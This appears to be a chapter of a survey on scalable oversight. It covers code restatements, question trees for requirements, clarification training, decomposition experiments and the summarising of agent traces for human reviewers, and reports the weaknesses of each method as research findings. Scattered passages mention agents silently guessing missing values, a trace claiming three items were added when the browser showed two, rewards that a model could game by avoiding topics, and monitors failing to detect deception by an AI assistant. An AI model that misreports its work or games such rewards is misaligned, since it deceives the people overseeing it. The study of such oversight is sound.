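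A conventional program, not the language model, writes the restatement by applying fixed rules to the code, so the restatement is much less likely to describe a calculation that the code does not perform. But the rules covered only common operations, and they failed on 13 of 159 requests in the user study. When Liu and colleagues fed unedited restatements back into the system, the output changed about 15% of the time. The wording also had to suit both the model and the user. The model handled the programmer's term "string" well, but the term meant nothing to most spreadsheet users, so the researchers replaced it with "text" after checking that the model could still handle it.

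They tested the method on 24 people. Half saw restatements, and the other half got general advice on writing requests, such as dividing the task into steps and stating what kind of result they expected. Everyone solved all three tasks. The groups did not differ significantly in time, number of requests or reported workload, but they recovered from failures differently. When participants asked how many Super Bowls New Orleans had won, the system sometimes counted games that the city had hosted. One participant saw immediately from the restatement that the system had used the wrong column. People who saw restatements were also better at recognising a half-right answer. They moved on from one to the next step 19 times, compared with 7 times in the other group.

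The study used OpenAI's Codex, a model long since superseded, and 14 of the 24 participants called themselves moderately or highly experienced programmers. But Liu and colleagues expected the problem to persist with better models, because people give those models harder and riskier tasks. The bakery owner's request supports them, since no agent, however capable, can tell from the word "regular" which customers she has in mind.

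### A tree of multiple-choice questions

A restatement helps someone who has a definite wish and will recognise it when they read it. But someone who commissions a whole website has hundreds of wishes, many half-formed, and would not get through a restatement of all the code. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026), the system questions the user before it builds anything. The questions lead to a requirements document, which describes what the software should do and is much easier to assess than the software.

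Suppose a user asks for a Spanish-language news site aimed at Peru. The system drafts a tree of topics with five branches: product overview, core functions, non-functional requirements (such as speed and reliability), business rules and user experience. It divides each branch into smaller topics and works through the smallest ones in turn. Under "product positioning", it asks which readers matter most. The options are professionals who follow public affairs, younger people engaged in public issues, and general readers tired of clickbait. The user ranks the professionals first and the general readers second, and gives a confidence of 0.8. The system then asks where the site should invest, and the user picks data journalism from four options.

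Users answer nearly all the questions by choosing or ranking options, because comparing options is easier than describing requirements from scratch. They can also answer "don't know" if a question is beyond them, or "don't care" if it is outside their concerns. The system explains the question in simpler terms after a "don't know", and drops the topic or tries another angle after a "don't care". It gives more guidance when the user's confidence is low.

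After each topic, the system summarises the answers, adds the summary to a running record of preferences and revises the rest of the tree. In the news example, it deleted a planned discussion of market analysis. When no topics remain, it writes the requirements document from the record.

To measure success, Zhou and colleagues needed to know what the user really wanted. They had language models write a detailed requirements document for each of a set of real websites, and they treated that document as the user's hidden intent. They then divided the intent into a set R of separate requirements, r₁ to rₘ. If D is the document that the system produces,

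Alignment score(D) = (1/|R|) × Σ 1[rᵢ is satisfied in D]

where the bracket counts 1 if D satisfies the requirement and 0 if it does not. The score is the share of the hidden requirements that D meets. If the intent contains 50 requirements and D meets 31 of them, the score is 0.62. The design is a form of sandwiching, with a language model as the judge in place of the experts.

The main test covered 37 websites. Another language model, DeepSeek-R1, played the non-expert user and could consult the hidden intent when it answered. Zhou and colleagues compared the tree with a free-form chat about the same request, and with commercial coding tools that wrote the document from the opening request alone.

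| Model writing the document | Coding tool, no conversation | Free-form chat | Tree of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.481 (Codex) | 0.503 | 0.670 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.597 (Claude Code) | 0.565 | 0.618 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.464 (Gemini CLI) | 0.359 | 0.554 |

The paper's headline figure, a 54% improvement, is the gain over free-form chat with Gemini, which had the lowest score in the table. The gain over Gemini CLI is 19%. The tree beat both alternatives by a third or more with GPT-5, but it beat Claude Code by only 3.5%. The coding tools could not ask the user questions, so the comparison does not show how well they would do if they could. Free-form chat did worse than no conversation with Claude and Gemini, perhaps because the final document stuck too closely to the topics the chat happened to cover.

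The question format accounted for some of the improvement, and the tree accounted for more. On core functions, closed questions without a tree raised the score by 4.7%, while adding the tree brought a gain of 11.7%, even with a small model updating it. The advantage also held in finished software. When Claude Opus 4.5 built websites from the documents, those that started from the tree scored 0.656, compared with 0.338 for those that started from a document written without any conversation.

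### Learning from "don't care"

Zhou and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train a smaller model to ask better questions. Their simplest reward needs no expert. It is a penalty equal to the share of the user's replies in a sequence of questions that were "don't care":

User reward = −(number of "don't care" replies) / (number of replies)

With this reward alone, the alignment score rose from 0.527 to 0.536. When GPT-5 updated the tree and wrote the document, the score rose from 0.616 to 0.629. Adding rewards from an evaluator that could see the hidden intent raised the scores to 0.559 and 0.659. The trained models also needed fewer turns to finish.

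These gains are small, and the user's signal alone did not help everywhere. Training covered only the product overview and core functions, and both improved, but in the original set-up the scores for non-functional requirements and business rules fell slightly. The reward also has a weakness in principle, because a model can get fewer "don't care" replies by avoiding subjects the user has never thought about. The bakery owner might well say she doesn't care how long the shop keeps customers' addresses, but she would still be better off if someone asked her.

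In the test with real people, one hired non-expert worked through ten cases using requirements that the researchers supplied. The scores rose as the conversations went on, and the user reported detailed control over the result. On 272 questions, the simulated user's answers matched those of human annotators 67.7% of the time, while the annotators matched one another 72.2% of the time, so it imitated single answers nearly as well as a second person would have.

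But both the simulated user and the hired one had a finished list of wishes. The bakery owner has not decided who pays for a cancelled cake, so there is no answer to look up. Real users also reveal their wishes gradually. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) compared simulated users with recordings of 89 real sessions with coding agents, in which people often raised a request only after something prompted it, such as a failing test. In 77.5% of the replayed sessions, a simulator given just the list of goals asked for something before the real user had. Zhou and colleagues' results therefore show how well a tree of questions extracts existing wishes, but they are much weaker evidence of whether it helps people form them.

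### What gets lost in each direction

A large medical experiment shows how badly a conversation with an AI can go when real people take part. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 adults in the UK written scenarios describing a patient's symptoms, habits and medical history. Participants had to choose what to do, on a scale from treating themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they suspected. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. Some participants talked to one of three models that were current in 2024 (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet searches.

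Given the full text of a scenario, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who used the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, significantly worse than the control group. The models alone chose the right course of action in 56.3% of cases. Their users did so in fewer than 44.2%, about the same as the control group.

Part of the loss came from what users told the model. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that in 16, the user's first message left out information the model needed. The user mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those 16. The scenarios deliberately included irrelevant details, and people who don't know medicine can't easily tell which symptoms matter. Some users also narrowed the conversation by asking, for example, whether stress could be the cause. Across all the conversations, the models mentioned a relevant condition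 in 66% to 73% of cases, well below their rate when given the full text.

Even more information was lost between the models' replies and people's final answers. A relevant condition appeared in about two-thirds of the conversations, but only about half as many final answers included one. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions people put in their final answers, 38.7% were correct, which is hardly better than picking from the suggestions at random. One participant explained a choice by saying that the AI "seemed pretty confident". The models were also inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one was advised to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

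In the first sandwiching experiments, people with a model did better than the model alone, but they were given the questions, so they didn't have to decide what was worth telling the model. Bean and colleagues' participants had to decide that themselves, as does anyone who describes a business to an AI agent. Newer models would probably do better on these scenarios by themselves, but Bean and colleagues consider it unclear whether the people using them would benefit.

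They also repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing the patients. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than the real participants. Their scores for naming conditions in each scenario showed no relationship to the real participants' scores, so they didn't indicate which scenarios real people would find hard. Any questioning method that researchers have tried mainly on simulated users, including the tree, needs the same test with real users.

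### Getting models to ask

Language models mostly wait for users to mention important details instead of asking for them. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 1,000 factual questions, more than half of them ambiguous. "Who played Annie?", for example, has different answers for the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014. When asked to judge whether a question was ambiguous, most of the models flagged between 60% and 80% of the ambiguous ones. When asked to answer the questions, even the models most inclined to seek clarification did so only about 5% of the time. They did so even less when given relevant Wikipedia passages.

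The gap is striking, but most of the models also called many clear questions ambiguous, so some of their apparent insight was only a tendency to give that answer. Su and Cardie suspect that the models are reluctant to ask because their training rewards answers people rate as helpful.

Telling a model to ask for clarification doesn't ensure that it asks when it needs to, at least if the model is small. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) gave a model clear and ambiguous questions about financial tables. An ambiguous question might request a company's operating loss when the table lists figures for both 2018 and 2019. One prompt made the model ask for clarification every time. Another let the model decide, and it asked about 33% of the ambiguous questions and 41% of the clear ones.

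They trained the model with two additional rewards instead. The first measures how much the user's reply helps, according to a copy of the model that does not change during training:

Gain = log P(correct answer | conversation with the reply) − log P(correct answer | conversation without it)

If the reply "2019" raises the copy's probability of the correct figure from 20% to 80%, the gain is ln 4 ≈ 1.39. The reply to a vague clarifying question changes this probability little, so the gain is small. The second reward depends on whether the training data labels a question as ambiguous or clear. The model gets a bonus for asking for clarification when the question is ambiguous, and a penalty for failing to ask in that case or for asking when the question is clear.

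After training, the model asked for clarification on 87% of the ambiguous questions and 26% of the clear ones, and its answers improved considerably. It would still annoy people, because only 16% of the questions in that collection are ambiguous. Out of every 100 questions, it would query about 14 that needed it and 22 that didn't. The training also depends on knowing the correct answer in advance. A financial table contains that answer, but the bakery has no correct refund policy until the owner chooses one.

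Current agents benefit greatly from asking questions when they are instructed to ask. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used 100 tasks based on real software jobs from the freelance marketplace Upwork, each of which had paid at least $4,000. The agent could question a simulated client who had the complete requirements, and then had to build the software without further contact.

| Share of tasks passing every test | No questions | Questions first | Complete requirements from the start |
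|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

GPT-6 Astra, the best of the nine models tested, scored 67% when it could ask questions. The very low scores without questions probably exaggerate the damage, because the tests required particular input and output formats, and an agent that guessed a different format would fail even if it understood the client's purpose. The gap between the last two columns is more informative, because the client would have answered any question and the agents still did not ask about everything they needed.

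A real client wouldn't have known all the requirements at the start either. In the Upwork conversations behind these tasks, an average of 69% of the requirements missing from the original request came up in the first quarter of the recorded period. The rest came up later, when a human freelancer could still adjust the work.

Asking more questions would uncover more of the missing requirements, but people stop answering. To account for this, *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) trains an assistant on simulated users who run out of patience. In its test with real people, participants try to get the assistant to reproduce a picture they have seen. The assistant can ask up to 15 questions, but participants may stop answering at any time. The right questions also depend on the user, because a request can be ambiguous to one person and clear to another,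 as *Let Me Clarify* (2026) points out. The bakery owner needs no help deciding how much notice to require for wedding cakes, but several questions about passwords could help her.

### What the menu leaves out

When the system writes the questions, it also determines which choices the user gets to make. Zhou and colleagues instruct their question-asker to consult the user on essential choices, but they let it skip a choice when it can identify the best option. The user never sees the skipped choices.

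One of their sessions with the hired user shows how a requirement can get lost. The task was to specify a tool that measures how quickly a website loads around the world. The requirements the user was working from called for three ways to reach the data: a web page, a connection for other programs and a command-line tool. The user answered "recommended" to menu questions about how sensitive the alerts should be and what should count as "slow", and chose global coverage when asked which regions to include. The resulting document included the web page but not the other two. None of the questions Zhou and colleagues print from this session is about ways to reach the data, and the user did not raise the subject.

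When a user answers "recommended", the system makes the decision, but the record lists it as the user's preference. Each answer also changes the questions that follow, so an early mistake can remove the topic that would have exposed it. If the bakery owner says at the start that her customers are families, the system may delete the branch on business accounts and never ask about monthly invoices for cafés. Zhou and colleagues warn that accumulated preferences may amplify early misunderstandings in this way, and say the method is not meant for safety-critical work.

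Their system partly guards against this. Some menus include an "other" option, and the instructions suggest asking now and then whether the options cover what the user cares about. Both help a user who has a wish in mind and notices that it is missing, but they do little for someone who would recognise the wish only if she saw it on the list.

Answering clarifying questions may also make people less careful. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), people who had answered them felt better understood, were more satisfied and reported less need to double-check the response. They did not rate the responses as significantly more useful (an average of 5.6, compared with 5.4 without the questions). Checking less is reasonable to the extent that the questions prevented mistakes. But a user can feel consulted even if the system never asked about the thing it guessed wrong.

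The bakery owner can protect herself by writing her own list before she sees the options the system offers. The list need not be technical. She could write down the last ten orders that went wrong, then check how each would have gone under the requirements document. This test doesn't depend on what the system considers important, though it can only cover problems she has already had.

She can also ask the agent to state the choices it made without consulting her, as Liu and colleagues' program did for the journalist. The program had counted missions by looking for the letters "STS", a choice no menu would have offered the journalist, and it described that choice afterwards in words she could correct.

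## Dividing the work into pieces the overseer can judge

The tree of questions divided a user's wishes into choices small enough to make one at a time. An overseer can try to divide the work itself in the same way, into pieces small enough to do or judge. This is called decomposition. The bakery owner can't tell whether her website is good, but she can check whether a confirmation email gives the right collection time, and she could answer a hundred questions of that size. She needs to know whether she could judge the website from those answers.

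### Iterated amplification

In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) based a training method called iterated amplification on decomposition. They designed it for tasks too big for any one person to do or judge, such as choosing between two designs for a city's transit system. A quick judgment may be poor, and the city would need ten years to see how a design turned out. But a person can ask which design serves passengers better, which costs more and what could go wrong with each. They can then divide the question about cost into construction, maintenance and disruption, and someone can estimate construction costs by looking up similar projects.

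Let H be the person and X the model in training. H receives a question, asks X several smaller questions, and combines the replies into an answer. In the paper, Amplify^H(X) denotes this team of one person and several copies of the model. X then trains on the team's answers until it can give them without the intermediate questions.

At first X answers at random, so H can answer only the easiest questions, and X learns to answer those. With X's help on easy questions, H can answer slightly harder ones, which X learns next. As this repeats, H and X together can always answer slightly harder questions than X can alone. To save H's time, a second model learns to imitate how H divides questions and combines answers.

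H expresses what makes one transit system better than another only by weighing the partial answers, for example cost against convenience. X is supposed to learn these value judgments along with the skill, without being given a score to maximise.

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five puzzles, with a simple program in place of H. In one puzzle, X is given a fixed way of shuffling 64 items and has to work out where an item ends up after many shuffles. To get the item's position after 20 shuffles, the program has X find its position after 10, and then find where an item starting from that position would be after 10 more. X learned all five puzzles almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the program that divided the questions, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers.

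Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that these results don't show that people can divide real tasks. They are optimistic because organisations often outperform individuals, and copies of a model should be easier to coordinate than employees, since they have no office politics. The division of labour also doesn't need to be efficient, because the model can learn from ten copies even if together they do only 10% better than one.

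### Summaries of summaries

OpenAI tried decomposition with human judges on a task that takes people days. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained versions of GPT-3 to summarise whole novels. GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time, so a program cut each book into about 200 chunks of roughly 600 tokens. The model summarised each chunk. The program then joined these summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and the model summarised each group, leaving about 20 summaries. Two more rounds, or occasionally more, reduced these to one. The model also received as many of the preceding summaries as would fit, as context for the story so far.

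Hired raters worked on one piece at a time, either writing a summary for the model to imitate or choosing the better of two that the model had written. A second model learned from these choices to predict which summary people would prefer, and the summariser was trained to write summaries that scored well on those predictions. At the upper levels, where the model was summarising earlier summaries, the raters compared the new summary with those earlier ones, not the book, which they had not read.

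This made feedback quick to collect. Reading a chunk and comparing two summaries of it took about four minutes, while reading a whole book took more than 12 hours and writing a summary took another hour. Feedback on whole books would therefore have taken over 50 times as long per example.

Wu and colleagues ran their final test on the 40 most popular books of 2020, which were too recent to be in GPT-3's training data. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated the model's summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. Over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and over 15% scored 5, and some human summaries received the same scores. On average, though, the model's summaries were clearly worse than the human ones, and many read like lists of events.

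The summaries of whole books also scored well below the summaries of the pieces, so someone who saw only the pieces' scores would have expected better book summaries than the model produced.

A model whose raters had judged only the summaries of the first 10 to 13 chunks of each book, and the summary that combined them, did about as well on whole books as one whose raters had judged every level of the tree. Further training on the upper levels made the largest model worse. Wu and colleagues could not fully explain this, but they noticed that raters agreed with each other less when the summaries they worked from were less coherent, so poor summaries lower in the tree also make the ones above them harder to judge.

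Although current models can process a whole novel at once, a person still needs the chunks to check a summary without reading the novel. To check a claim that a character dies, for example, she can follow it down the tree to one page and read that page.

### How good pieces make a bad whole

Suppose a job has 50 pieces, each with an independent 98% chance of being right. The chance that all 50 are right is 0.98^50, or about 36%. To bring it up to 95%, each piece would have to be right 99.9% of the time.

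A wrong detail in the summary of one chunk usually disappears when the summaries are combined and summarized again, though in a program one wrong line can ruin the whole thing. If three people or models do each piece independently and the majority decides, the chance that all 50 pieces are right rises from 36% to 94%.

That improvement depends on the three making different mistakes, and copies of one model often make the same ones. The 36% figure also depends on errors being independent. If all 50 pieces go wrong in the same 2% of cases, the whole job is right 98% of the time. If no two pieces ever go wrong together, there is a mistake somewhere every time, because 50 × 2% = 100%. An overseer who knows only that each piece is 98% reliable therefore can't tell where the reliability of the whole job falls between 0% and 98%. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives two reasons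 why decomposition may not be enough to supervise AI research. Existing methods cannot recombine uncertain judgments whose errors are correlated, and the pieces still require judgment.

An overseer with little time could check only the pieces that the system is unsure about, an approach discussed in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026). This saves her effort when the system's confidence reliably predicts whether it is right, but she never sees the pieces that it gets confidently wrong.

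A piece can also be wrong because whoever did it lacked context. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants to dance, but the model, which saw only the passage and some earlier summaries, wrote that he had asked for her hand in marriage. A rater with the same passage could easily have approved that summary. Earlier summaries help with what has already happened in a story, but not with what comes later. In a detective novel, for example, the model may leave out a muddy boot in chapter two because nothing yet shows that it matters.

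Other flaws appear only when the pieces are put together. Wu and colleagues give the example of a resentment that builds through a novel in details too small to include in any chapter summary. Every chapter summary may be fair, and the summary of the book may still miss its main theme. Software can have this kind of flaw too. One part of the bakery's website checks whether a cake is left, and another takes the payment. Each works when tested alone, but if two customers order at the same moment, both can pass the check before either has paid, and the shop sells its last cake twice.

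The purpose of a check can get lost in the same way. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes a study from the same year in which researchers split tasks into subtasks and delegated some of them. This helped with factual questions and reading comprehension but failed completely at detecting deception by an AI assistant. The subtasks covered what a conversation was about, not whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously, so even correct answers to all of them could reveal nothing about deception.

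### Can people solve hard problems in small pieces?

Ought, a non-profit research organisation, spent several years studying this question with human participants. It used the term "factored cognition" for the idea that people can solve complex problems through small subtasks that each make sense alone. Someone working on part of a physics problem need not even know that it concerns physics, whereas employees who divide up a job in most companies know what the job is.

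Ought (2018) began with reading questions from the SAT, an American college admission test. Groups of seven to ten people split each question into pieces among themselves, usually with 90 seconds for each piece. A question that one person could answer in five to ten minutes took a group at least one to two hours. The sessions lasted an hour, so the groups finished few questions. Ought thought the groups could learn to answer such questions reliably with more time and practice, and judged factored cognition "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard".

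In a second experiment that autumn, which Goldhaber and Evans describe in *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, 103 programmers worked on mathematical puzzles in relay. Each had ten minutes to read the previous players' notes and code, add something and hand over. One person working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle. The players started 40 puzzles, spent 48 hours in total and solved four. In the longest chain, of 41 players, a mistake in a single line of code remained to the end because nobody could understand the whole program and find the mistake in ten minutes.

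One player recalled opening ten pages of notes with no clear next step, and sometimes spending the entire ten minutes reading. Progress was easier when someone had left a task that made sense on its own, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Goldhaber and Evans draw only weak conclusions, because the players had little practice, many puzzles attracted only a few players, and nobody ran a proper comparison with people working alone.

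In 2019 Ought switched from having people produce answers in pieces to having them judge answers in pieces. If an expert can already produce a good answer, people don't need to build it again from pieces. In a talk, Ought's founder, Andreas Stuhlmüller, gave the example of a judge who has to decide whether Project Habakkuk, a British wartime plan for an aircraft carrier made of ice and wood pulp, could have worked. Two experts have read an article on the subject that the judge has not read. One says the plan had fundamental problems, and the other says it failed only because military commanders opposed it.

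The judge asks for the best argument and hears that a television programme built a boat out of the material. The next question is whether the presenters thought a full-sized ship would work, and one of the experts produces a quotation in which they doubt it. Anyone can read that quotation and settle the point, which then helps answer the original question.

In the experiments that Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) describes, the questions were about album reviews. One expert was honest, and the other tried to make the judge accept a wrong answer. Each judge could read at most 650 characters and ask at most six questions. Each question went to a different judge, who faced the same choice between two experts. Ought could not show that the honest expert reliably won. The process also became unmanageable. In the most extreme case, 22 people had completed 195 assignments on 42 subquestions after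 more than two months without answering the original question.

### Judging an argument one step at a time

Ought (2020) then tried a smaller version with fixed arguments. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and made a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert supported the claim with several subclaims, and each subclaim with quotations. A second expert added quotations against each step. Each judge saw only one step and estimated how likely it was to hold. If the judges rejected any step, the whole claim counted as false.

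There were 49 such arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones. People who saw only the claim did no better than chance. With the best settings, the step-by-step method accepted 11 claims, 10 of which were true, but it also rejected 14 of the 24 true claims. Overall, it classified 69% of the claims correctly.

Even that figure overstates the method's accuracy, because the researchers chose their settings after seeing the data. Judges disagreed widely about the same step, so the result depended on how their estimates were combined. The best setting in effect followed the most doubtful judge of each step and rejected the step if that judge gave it less than about a one in four chance of being correct. When the researchers used the median judge and required 75%, accuracy fell to 55%.

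Judges accepted a false claim that a reviewer was glad a film's political message had spread around the world despite a ban in China. According to the subclaims, the reviewer discussed the film's politics and was excited that it was spreading. In fact, the reviewer was pleased by the film's artistic treatment of history. The expert arguing against the claim could use only quotations, and no quotation could show that the evidence for the political part was missing. Ought examined nine false claims that had passed under one setting and found that judges had overlooked missing evidence of this kind in eight of them.

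Short quotations were misleading in other ways. One review called a group of activists "kids" and "brats", which made it plausible that they were high-school students. Remarks scattered through the review showed that they were older, but no single short quotation did. Ought proposed letting experts explain their objections in their own words and using larger trees with simpler steps, but had tried neither. Larger trees would give the judges more chances to reject a true claim by mistake.

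All these experiments were small, and most participants were new to the work, so their results are weak evidence against factored cognition, but they also give no evidence that it works for anything harder than a page of text.

### Dividing by expertise

Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, keep the task whole and divide the judging among specialists. Suppose an AI system diagnoses patients whose cases are too difficult for any one doctor. A cardiologist may not know what is wrong with a patient but may be sure that it is not heart disease. Yin and colleagues use the term "complementary label" for a statement like this, which rules out one answer without identifying the right one.

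The procedure needs questions with a fixed list of K possible answers and one specialist for each answer. For each question, the evaluator picks a specialist at random and asks whether the answer lies in that specialist's field. The evaluator learns the correct answer if the reply is yes, and rules out one of the K answers if it is no.

The evaluator then compares the system's answers with the ruled-out ones. If the system is right, its answer is never the ruled-out one. If it is wrong, its answer is one of K − 1 wrong answers, and the specialist was equally likely to rule out any of them. The rejections therefore expose one in K − 1 of the system's mistakes. Let A be the system's accuracy and q the share of questions on which it avoided the ruled-out answer. Then

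1 − q = (1 − A) / (K − 1)

and solving for A gives the estimator:

A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

If specialists review 400 questions with four possible answers each, on average they will confirm their own field as the answer on 100 and reject it on 300. Suppose the system gave the rejected answer on 20 of those 300. The share of the 300 on which it avoided the rejected answer is q = 280/300 ≈ 0.933, so its estimated accuracy is A = 3 × 0.933 − 2 = 0.80. Specialists catch a third of the mistakes on average by rejecting answers this way, so the system probably made 60 mistakes on the 300 questions.

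Multiplying by three also multiplies the effect of chance. The standard deviation of this estimate, a measure of how far it typically is from the true value, is 4.3 percentage points. If the evaluator had the correct answers to the same 300 questions, it would be 2.3 points. The evaluator can improve the estimate by combining it with the system's score on the 100 confirmed questions, giving more weight to the more precise one. This lowers the standard deviation here to 2.9 points.

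An evaluator who uses rejections instead of correct answers needs 1 + (K − 2)/A times as many to be equally precise, where K is the number of options and A is the system's accuracy. That is 3.5 times as many for a system that is right 80% of the time on four options, and 71 times as many for one that is right 20% of the time on 16 options.

Yin and colleagues checked the method on standard tests whose answers they knew. The table gives average accuracy over three runs, in percent, with the typical standard deviation of a single run. The second and third columns of figures use 300 labels each (120 for GPQA). The last column adds a larger set of rejections to the known answers, K − 1 for each.

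| Test of GPT-5-nano | Full answer key | Known answers only | Rejections only | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (exams in many subjects) | 78.0 | 78.3 ± 2.4 | 77.0 ± 8.0 | 78.0 ± 1.8 |
| MedQA (medical licensing) | 92.7 | 92.9 ± 1.5 | 92.7 ± 2.7 | 91.9 ± 1.1 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 59.5 | 64.2 ± 4.4 | 59.2 ± 9.4 | 65.1 ± 3.3 |

The estimates behave as the formula predicts, but no specialist took part in the tests. The researchers generated every rejection from the answer keys, including for the medical abstracts and Japanese financial reports, so no rejection was wrong. Real specialists would make mistakes, and the formula magnifies some of them. If specialists failed to recognise 10% of the cases in their own field, they would sometimes reject the correct answer. With four options, a system that is right 80% of the time would then have an estimated accuracy of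 about 73%.

An evaluator who wants to test one system once can more simply send each question to the specialist in the field the system named. A yes means the system was right and a no means it was wrong, and no multiplication is needed. Random assignment is more useful when the same labels have to serve for many systems. Yin and colleagues used such labels with two programs that search for good ways to combine several calls to a language model and need a score for every combination they try. Combinations found with the help of rejections beat hand-designed ones on three tests, although the researchers reported whichever of two scoring methods had done better.

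The method measures how often a system is right, so it can help an overseer decide whether to use that system. She can't use it to determine whether a particular answer is right unless the specialist she happened to ask has confirmed or ruled out that answer. The method also requires a list of possible answers that includes the correct one, and a specialist for each answer.

Yin and colleagues suggest that some open-ended problems can take this form. When a large piece of software fails, for example, the engineer responsible for each part can say whether the fault is in that part. This would find many faults, but it would miss the one that sells the bakery's last cake twice, because the engineers who wrote the stock check and the payment page could each truthfully report that their own part works.

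## Summaries and records of what the system did

An AI agent also divides its work into pieces, but it chooses the pieces itself and usually works on them while nobody is watching. Suppose the bakery owner asks one evening whether switching to another card-payment company would save her money, then goes home. The agent works for three hours, and in the morning she finds a final report that recommends switching, with an estimated saving of £900 a year. Above the report is the plan the agent made at the start, with a short summary under each step. If she opens a step, she sees that part of the trace, which records each search, click and calculation, along with the agent's stated reasons and screenshots of the web pages it visited.

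The recommendation could be wrong because of a single action among hundreds. For example, the agent might have guessed the new company's refund fee because it could not find it. The guess is in the trace, but the owner might have to read for an hour to reach it. The final report takes a minute to read but may not mention the guess. Whoever shortens the record has to decide what she needs to know, and can easily leave out the step that went wrong, because the agent did not treat it as a mistake.

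Most of a trace doesn't help a reader check the answer. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) examined the traces of 96 jobs that agents had done on the web, such as finding the cheapest flat in a city. The traces averaged 12.3 steps, and a reader needed only 3.1 of them to see how the agent had reached its answer. The rest were pages loading, scrolling, failed clicks and abandoned searches. Sorting the steps of these short jobs took about 20 hours.

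### Three studies of one agent's trace

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested how well people find an agent's mistakes from such records. They used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft Research program whose agent operates a web browser. Each of their three studies had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who had some experience with agents.

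In the first study, participants gave the agent three jobs at once. They could edit its plan, take over the browser or try again. Adding a pizza to an online order went wrong in one of nine completed attempts, and listing a website's tuna appetisers went wrong in five of ten. The third job was to work out how much a family would save on four visits to the Seattle Aquarium by buying annual passes. Ten of twelve attempts ended with a wrong answer.

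In the most common fault, which occurred six times, the agent could not find the child's ticket price and estimated it. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of those three reached the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which has separate prices for residents. Only two people found out, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching. In the failed pizza order, the participant believed the trace, which listed three added items, although the browser showed only two.

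Some participants had doubts but did not follow them up. One saw that the agent was not on the aquarium's official website and decided, "I'm just gonna trust it". Others changed what they wanted after seeing the results or accepted five recipes out of six as good enough. If a person decides what counts as an error while reading, an agent cannot determine it in advance.

For the second study, the researchers wrote three kinds of summary by hand. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. A "citation" summary was a short explanation of the answer, with phrases linked to screenshots. A "specification" listed the requirements the answer had to meet, with a tick beside each one the agent had met, and then the assumptions the agent had made. Participants looked at finished jobs and decided whether each answer was right, wrong or impossible to confirm.

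| | Flowchart | Citation | Specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts on wrong answers | 39% | 52% | 65% |
| Correct verdicts on right answers | 92% | 83% | 100% |
| Average time per answer, in seconds | 390 | 390 | 525 |

The specification did best and the flowchart worst, but the difference in the top row is only between 15 and 9 correct verdicts out of 23. Each design also had its own three questions, so the specification may have had easier ones. People who used the specification spent longer and went back to the full trace more often, which may explain part of its advantage.

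Participants who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. One explained, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did". A flowchart can show that the agent opened the right website and the right page, but it looks the same whether the agent then read the right line or the wrong one. But participants also struggled when they were not shown the process. Some found the specification confusing because they could not see how its items fitted together.

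The final design therefore kept the full trace and put the requirements and assumptions underneath, each linked to the relevant passages and screenshots. Symbols marked each requirement as met, contradicted by the evidence, or unknown. Twelve new participants judged eight answers each, four with this design and four with the ordinary trace. Half of the answers were wrong.

### What twelve people can show

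Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report the results as Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in units of how much individual results vary:

g = J × (average with the new design − average with the old one) / standard deviation

J is a correction slightly below 1, needed because small samples tend to exaggerate the ratio. When participants correctly rejected a wrong answer, they took 229.6 seconds on average with the new design and 270.8 with the old one. The standard deviation of the two groups combined was about 61.7 seconds, and J was 0.97, so

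g = 0.97 × (229.6 − 270.8) / 61.7 ≈ −0.65

An effect size of 0.2 is conventionally considered small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, whatever the sign. If the times follow a bell curve, an effect of −0.65 means that about 74% of the times recorded with the old design were longer than the average time with the new one.

With so few people, the true effect could be quite different. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from −1.54 (a very large time saving) to 0.12 (a slight loss). Across all answers, not only the errors people caught, the effect on time was just −0.29.

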